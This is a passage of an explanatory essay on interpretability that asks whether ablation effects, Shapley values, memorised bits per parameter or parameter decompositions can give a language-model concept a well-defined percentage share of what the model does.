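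Removing heads one at a time from the intact model doesn't reliably reveal such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like a head that does nothing, since removing either has no effect. They instead measure each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads damaged the model about as much but exposed the backups no better than chance, so the result depended on which heads were removed, not just on the amount of damage.

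How much a model compensates for removed heads can change greatly with its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of name task on six Pythia models trained on the same data. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 points to the margin. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network made up about 0.55 points, so the margin rose slightly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin fell by about 0.38 points. Measured by the final margin, heads with the same direct contribution would be worth about −0.05 points in the smaller model and 0.38 in the larger.

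Part of the explanation is that some heads, called copy-suppression heads, lower the score of a name the model is about to predict, even when no heads have been removed. They reduced the margin by about 1.1 points in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. When Gupta and colleagues removed the heads that retrieve the name, there was less to suppress, so the suppression shrank, and it could shrink more in the smallest model.

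Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. They tested four models from different families on true and false statements. Of 81 directions that could respond to the main truth neurons, 68 did so in rough proportion to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at other doses well, which suggests that these directions always push against the signal, and push less when it weakens, rather than switching on only when it is lost. The experiments cover one task and use directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth, so it is too early to say that all backups work this way.

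A component that consistently counteracts another makes shares as hard to define as a backup component does. Suppose one neuron adds 10 points to an answer's score, and a second component subtracts 0.6 points for every point the neuron adds, so the total is 4. Removing the neuron also removes the second component's effect, and the score falls from 4 to 0, a loss of 100%. Removing the second component instead raises the score from 4 to 10, a loss of −150%. The two losses add up to −50%.

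Parts of a model also often oppose each other in ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven open model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In the five families that have it, removing a layer also leaves the next one with less to correct, so the measured effect includes the change in what the next layer does.

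### One weight among billions

By contrast, removing some parts destroys nearly everything a model can do. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one such parameter in the feed-forward part of an early layer of Llama-7B, which has nearly 7 billion parameters. Setting it to zero made the model produce gibberish and lowered its average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. Setting 7,000 other unusually large weights to zero, including some larger than this one, only lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

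The weight helps produce one very large activation, which persists through the later layers whatever the prompt is. Without the weight, the model shifts most of its probability to common words and punctuation. For example, its top prediction after "Summer is hot. Winter is" changed from "cold", at 81%, to "the", at 9%. Restoring the large activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

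The experiment also shows that an ablation percentage depends on what counts as 100%:

| Measure | Before | After | Change as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70.1% | 35.1% | 50% lower |
| Accuracy above random guessing (about 29%) | 41.5 points | 6.6 points | 84% lower |
| Loss on Wikipedia text | 1.74 | 7.10 | 309% higher |

The loss figures are the natural logarithms of the published perplexities, 5.67 and 1,211. (A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.) However the table is read, it makes no sense to say that one weight holds 50%, 84% or 309% of what Llama-7B can do, because removing one weight can disable abilities that also depend on many others.

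Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), setting between one and six of the published weights to zero in each. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. In OLMo-7B it went from 9.6 to about 42,000, yet accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The apparent severity of the same removal therefore depends on the measure used.

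In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights instead and found no effect. Size is therefore a poor guide to finding such weights, though those models may still have some. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports a similar fragility in neurons, where switching off 3 to 10 destroyed a model's language ability.

A weight can be essential to a model's performance without being a good place to store new learning. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 weights they had ranked highest in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to 26%, about chance. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once.

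### Lewontin's argument about causes

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that had the effect in the intact network or with the layers that compensate when it is removed. Philosophers and biologists faced the same problem long before anyone ablated a language model.

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) criticises attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each person's contribution by counting the bricks they laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no such count, and it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. When causes work together like this, there is no fact about what fraction of the result is due to each.

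Lewontin's target was the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a population among its causes. An example with two varieties of a plant shows what goes wrong:

| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Variety B | 10 cm | 40 cm |

Variety explains 0% of the variance in height if all the plants grow in poor soil, and 100% if they all grow in rich soil. With equal numbers in each of the four groups, variety explains 17%, soil explains 67%, and the remaining 17% is an interaction that can't be assigned to either alone. All these percentages are correct, but they describe populations of plants and don't measure how many centimetres of a particular plant's height are due to its variety.

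Ablation measures how much a particular plant's height changes when one factor is replaced, and the interaction between variety and soil is a problem here too. Suppose a plant of variety B is 40 cm tall in rich soil. Replacing variety B with A reduces the height by 20 cm, or 50%, and replacing the rich soil with poor soil reduces it by 30 cm, or 75%. These reductions add up to 125%.

*Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) places the 1974 paper within Lewontin's wider campaign against biological determinism, but the paper's logical point doesn't depend on that debate. *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* (Freese, 2006) says that several of the 1974 paper's correct observations were still under-appreciated three decades later.

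A defender of shares could answer that transformers are more like the two bricklayers. Every attention head and feed-forward block adds a vector to the residual stream, and if we hold the last rescaling step fixed, an answer's final score is exactly the sum of what the parts added. The direct effects McGrath and colleagues measured are such contributions, and can serve as well-defined shares of one score on one prompt.

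However, they are shares of the last step only. A late layer's contribution depends on the output of earlier layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large effects on the answer, although those layers had almost no direct effect on it, so they acted mainly through later layers. Some direct contributions are also negative. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that the copy-suppression heads contributed about −9% of the margin between the right and wrong names.

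### The Shapley value

The best reply to Lewontin is the Shapley value, from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for a group of players to divide what they earn together when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. It also applies to the parts of a model.

Start with all the parts removed and put them back one at a time. Credit each part with the improvement that occurs when it returns, and then average this credit over every possible order. As a formula, part i gets

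φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of parts, S runs over every set of parts that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the model's performance when only the parts in S are working. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order.

If either of two parts is enough on its own, the part restored first gets 100% of the credit and the other gets none. Each part comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages 50%. If the model needs both parts, the one restored second gets all the credit, and each again averages 50%. The improvements in any order add up to the total improvement, so the averages do too.

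| Case | Effect of removing each part | Sum | Shapley values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0% and 0% | 0% | 50% and 50% | 100% |
| The model needs both | 100% and 100% | 200% | 50% and 50% | 100% |
| Independent parts | 60% and 40% | 100% | 60% and 40% | 100% |
| Core and counterweight | 100% and −150% | −50% | 175% and −75% | 100% |

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four reasonable conditions: the credits add up to the total, parts with interchangeable roles get equal credit, a part that never makes a difference gets none, and when two tasks are scored together, each part's credit is the sum of its credits for the separate tasks. Someone who accepts these conditions therefore has a definite answer to a question that Lewontin thought had none.

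The values can also help decide which parts of a model to remove. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) treats the layers of a language model as players and estimates their contributions to choose which ones to cut. The pruned models had the lowest or nearly the lowest perplexity among the layer-removal methods compared. Estimates are necessary because the number of combinations doubles with each added component. A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion sets of layers to test, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 10^43 sets.

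But the Shapley value depends on the list of parts. In the story about the runner, suppose that either the motivation part or the copying part is enough, so motivation gets 50%. A second investigator finds that the motivation part consists of two neurons, each of which would be enough alone, and so lists three redundant parts. Each comes first in a third of the orders and gets 33%, so the two motivation neurons together get 67%, even though the model and its behavior are the same.

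One could avoid this by dividing the credit among concepts first and then among the parts of each concept. Motivation would keep its 50% however many neurons it had, but its share would depend on the list of concepts. If someone decides that the copying part serves two concepts, each with a sufficient part of its own, motivation's share falls to 33%.

Units defined by the architecture, such as attention heads, are more promising. The list of heads is fixed, so with enough computing time the Shapley value of each head would be a definite number for a given task. These values would be shares for heads, though, and combining them into a share for motivation would still require a rule for heads that take part in several concepts.

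The value also depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the missing parts. In the earlier example of a field measuring 20 by 30 metres, if a missing side counts as zero, the field has no area until both sides are present, and each side gets 50%. If a missing side counts as 10 metres, the area starts at 100 square metres and grows by 500. Lengthening the first side from 10 to 20 metres adds 100 if it is done first and 300 if it is done second, for an average of 200, so the shorter side gets 40% and the longer one 60%. Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation in a language model changes the baseline in the same way.

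An ablation's effect size also depends on the texts and the task. Removing the French neuron in the smallest Pythia model raised the loss on French text by 8%, but in a collection where only 1% of the text was French, the overall rise would be closer to 0.08%. The neuron's Shapley value, if computed on that collection, would be correspondingly small.

Finally, the Shapley value gives the same 50% whether either part alone is enough or the model needs both. Deleting the motivation part would lose nothing in the first case but ruin the answer in the second. Knowing what motivation does for the model requires the effects of deleting each part alone and both together, which can't be worked out from the 50%.

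### What an ablation percentage can state

An ablation percentage is well-posed when it states the change in a named measure, on named inputs, under a named replacement. Ahmad and colleagues report one such percentage. They took pairs of true and false statements that Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged correctly and measured the margin by which the model scored the right verdict above the wrong one. They then gave a single neuron the activation it had on the opposite statement, much as the J-space experiments swapped one item for another. The combined margin fell from 7.78 to 3.67, a 52.7% drop that they call the neuron's "core share". In the three other models they tested, swapping a pair of neurons gave core shares between 53.9% and 56.6%.

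Such a large effect from one neuron is remarkable, and other researchers can check the number. But a swap reverses the neuron's signal as well as removing it. If the margin falls in a straight line as the signal weakens, holding the neuron at the midpoint would lower the margin by only about 26%. The 52.7% also doesn't leave 47.3% for the rest of the model, because many of the other directions push against the verdict and the neuron can only act through later layers.

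A claim about motivation could take the same form: "Replacing the strength of this direction with its average, on these 10,000 passages from novels, raises the loss by 30%." This claim would be either true or false, and it would be a surprising discovery if true, even if replacing the direction for French raised the loss by another 90%.

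## Whether stored bits or separable weight components could supply a unit

Ablation effects can add up to far more than 100% because nothing limits their total. A model's weights, however, can hold only a finite number of bits, and a model that fills them with one list of random facts has no room for another. If a concept took up some of those bits, its share would be a percentage of that finite capacity.

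### Measuring capacity with random strings

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A language model's predictions can be used to compress text, because a token to which the model gives probability p needs log₂(1/p) bits to encode. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text needs.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this to measure how much a model can store. They trained GPT-2-style models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a string contains 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. It has no pattern to learn, so a model can reduce the number of bits needed to encode it only by storing the string itself. If a trained model gives every token in a string a probability of 1/2, encoding the string with the model takes 64 bits, and the model has memorised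 the other 640.

The researchers added up the memorised bits over all strings and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 per parameter. The average over many model shapes was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%. These figures, usually rounded to 3.6, are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

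*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gave an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on short biographies of made-up people and counted only the tokens that carried facts, such as a birth date or an employer. Each person's facts came to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The models reached 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit per parameter after 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20.

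*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts the published range at 2 to 4 bits, but four newer papers, all from 2026, report lower measurements: *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues); *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy); *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*; and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, which tested a small set of extra weights added to a finished model.

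| Measurement | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.5–3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | At least 1,560 random facts | 2.04–2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Made-up biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | About 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in the added weights only | At least 2.00 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78–0.83 |
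| Nguyen and colleagues | Random sequences of zeros and ones | 0.5–1 |

The range in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) is based on the biographies and the random token strings. The wider spread here means that bits per parameter depends on the material, the training and which parameters one counts. In the largest experiment by Basareh and colleagues, the model memorised 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and 99% of its parameters were in the embedding table. Storing all those bits in the other 4,617 parameters would require about 150 bits each, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the table.

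### A valid percentage of stored bits

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they can hold about 450 million bits. If the model has perfectly memorised 100,000 random strings of 64 bits, those strings account for 6.4 million bits, or 1.4% of its capacity.

This is a proper share because it is measured against a defined resource and has a rule for what belongs to the strings. A second, independent set of 100,000 strings would take another 1.4%, and the model would be full at about seven million strings. Rotating the axes of a layer or rescaling a neuron's weights doesn't change the result, because neither changes the model's predictions. The figure does depend on the measured capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, the same strings would take 2.6%.

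Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent data, the bits a model stores about individual strings can't sum to more than the total it has stored, but they can sum to less. For example, a model that stores only whether two random bits are equal has no information about either bit alone, but it has one bit of information about the pair.

Likewise, 1.4% of the stored bits does not mean 1.4% of the parameters. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on one set of random sequences and then on another. The models forgot the first set but learned the second faster than they had learned the first, so they had acquired something useful for memorising in general. In one-layer models, putting the old feed-forward weights back while keeping the new attention weights restored above-chance recall of the first set. The feed-forward weights evidently held much of the content, while the attention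 weights supplied information that helped with any sequence, so there is no reason to assign those attention weights to one sequence rather than another.

### Why a concept is not a set of random strings

Random strings have nothing in common, so storing one doesn't make another cheaper. Most human knowledge isn't like this.

A hypothetical model has memorised the occupation and goal of each of 1,000 characters in novels. There are 16 occupations and 16 goals, all equally common, so storing either list alone takes 4 bits per character, or 4,000 bits. If occupations and goals were unrelated, storing both lists would take 8,000 bits. But if each occupation goes with only two of the goals, a character's goal takes just one more bit once the occupation is stored, and both lists fit into 5,000 bits (ignoring a small table of which goals go with which occupations).

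The common part, or mutual information, is 4,000 + 4,000 − 5,000 = 3,000 bits. It is as much about goals as about occupations. Goals get 80% of the total if we count them first, 20% if we count them last and 50% if we divide the common part equally. The equal split is the Shapley value for two subjects, so it too could change if someone added a third.

Real transformers save space in this way. Basareh and colleagues compared unrelated facts with facts that follow from one another, such as a sibling relation that holds in both directions, or a mother's parent being a grandparent. With 360 or more facts, models could memorise the related facts with less width than the unrelated ones. This saving appeared only after an extensive search for good training settings. With a limited search, both kinds of facts needed the same width, so how much space two subjects share depends on how well training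 went as well as on the subjects.

Memorisation is also hard to separate from general learning when the training data is ordinary text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that also held for new text. The researchers suggest this happens because a full model has to share information between passages. They measure memorisation by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If a sentence takes 40 bits to encode under the reference model and 25 under the trained model, the trained model has memorised 15 bits of it. With a better reference model, which encodes the sentence in 28 bits, the figure drops to 3.

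Most of a chatbot's knowledge about motivation is presumably general, for example that people who train hard often want to win. The method was designed to exclude such knowledge and has no rule for dividing it among subjects.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the data and doesn't require anyone to name a concept in advance. It looks for components that add up to the original weights, such that the model needs only a few of them for any one input.

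A small case shows how the inputs can determine the split. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, can be written as a sum in many ways, including these two:

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[½, ½], [½, ½]] + [[½, −½], [−½, ½]]

If every input lies along one of the two axes, the top split needs one component per input and the bottom split needs both. If the inputs lie along the diagonals, the reverse is true. If they point in all directions, neither split needs fewer components, and there is no preferred way to split the weights.

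*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the attribution-based version. For each input, the method estimates how much every component contributed to the output, then runs the model again with only the top few. It trains the components to keep the output the same and penalises complicated ones. Each component is as large as the whole model, so the method needs a lot of computing resources.

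*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller pieces, each a rank-one matrix that reads one direction in a layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. A separate network predicts how important each piece is for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then shrinks each piece by a random amount, but never below the fraction set by its importance. A piece with importance 0.2 may shrink to any level between 20% and 100% of its strength, and the output should hardly change. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also describes a related method that reconstructs gradients, the signals that guide training, rather than the weights.

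In toy models, these methods recovered known mechanisms even when the mechanisms were spread over several neurons or layers, or worked on features in superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far in this line of work. Its method shrinks components at random and also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage. This search prevents the method from creating a separate component for every training example, which would reveal nothing about the model.

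They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, but left out the embeddings, which hold more than half of the parameters. About 10,000 weight components remained in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average. Many had a clear role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but".

With all the pieces, the decomposed model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces that the method marked as important for each token, the loss was 2.94, about the same as the original's after 12% of its training. A longer search could also find sets of "unimportant" pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. So the decomposition captures a good deal of the computation, but the method doesn't yet reliably separate needed pieces from unneeded ones.

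### What a full decomposition would leave open

If a method like this worked on a full-sized chatbot, it would meet some of the conditions for a share better than anything else considered so far. The components would come from the model's own weights and together account for all of them. The number of components might not depend on the dictionary size a researcher chose. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly stricter count, while the number used by two rival methods kept rising.

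Components that add up to the total weights don't necessarily have meaningful percentages. Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 2, with a motivation component contributing (3, −1) and a French component contributing (1, 3). If we measure each component's share by how far it points in the direction of the total, each gets 50%. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one leaves a ReLU neuron's behaviour unchanged, but raises motivation's share to 73%.

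Counting components avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide which ones belong to motivation. In the small model, one pair of attention components helps the model attend to recent tokens. Each is necessary on more than 96% of tokens, so both contribute to sentences about motives and to nearly everything else.

Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces that are often needed together, without using human labels. A setting, α, controls how readily pieces merge. With 10,000 groups, two equally common pieces merge if α is below about 6.6 when each is needed in half the cases where the other is, and below about 1.7 when each is needed in a fifth of those cases. At α = 1 both pairs would merge, and at α = 3 only the first pair would. Neither setting would produce a group matching "motivation" unless the model happened to divide its use of weights the same way that human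 concept does.

The split may not be unique either. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity between matched pieces was 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score about 0.01. The two directions that make up each piece matched better, at around 0.5, but two runs could still produce the same number of pieces but different ones. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has a whole space of equally good decompositions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* treats it as an open empirical question whether large networks store their mechanisms as a simple sum.

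### Could a convention settle it?

A defender of shares might answer that many widely accepted percentages depend on conventions. National accounts leave out unpaid housework but include an estimate of the rent homeowners would pay if they were tenants in their own homes. When a car factory outsources its floor cleaning, manufacturing's share of the economy falls and services' share rises, even though the same work gets done. People still treat "manufacturing is 10% of the economy" as meaningful. Interpretability researchers could likewise agree on a decomposition method, a collection of texts, a definition of motivation and a rule for dividing shared components, which would make "Motivation has 30%" either true or false.

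An agreed convention could give the 30% a meaning, and that would be a real improvement. But the figure would be relative to the convention, and people who make such claims today have no convention in mind. National accounts can start from payments already recorded in money, which make up most of the economy, and use conventions to settle the difficult cases. Transformers have no such records, so a convention would have to set how much each part counts as well as where each concept begins and ends. In the example of the characters in novels, changing only the rule moved the share for goals from 20% to 80%.

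A convention can still be useful if it makes accurate predictions. Bits per parameter depends on the training set-up, but Morris and colleagues used it to predict how easily someone could tell whether a text had been in a model's training data. For three versions of GPT-2 XL, which is about 75 times larger than the biggest models in the capacity experiments, they predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95, where guessing would score 50, and measured 54.6, 71.1 and 95.9.

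Researchers could also define motivation's share by convention and use it to compare models, as they can with an autoencoder's budget. The share would have to differ more between models than it does between two random seeds. Researchers could then test whether a model with a larger share is better at explaining why people do things.
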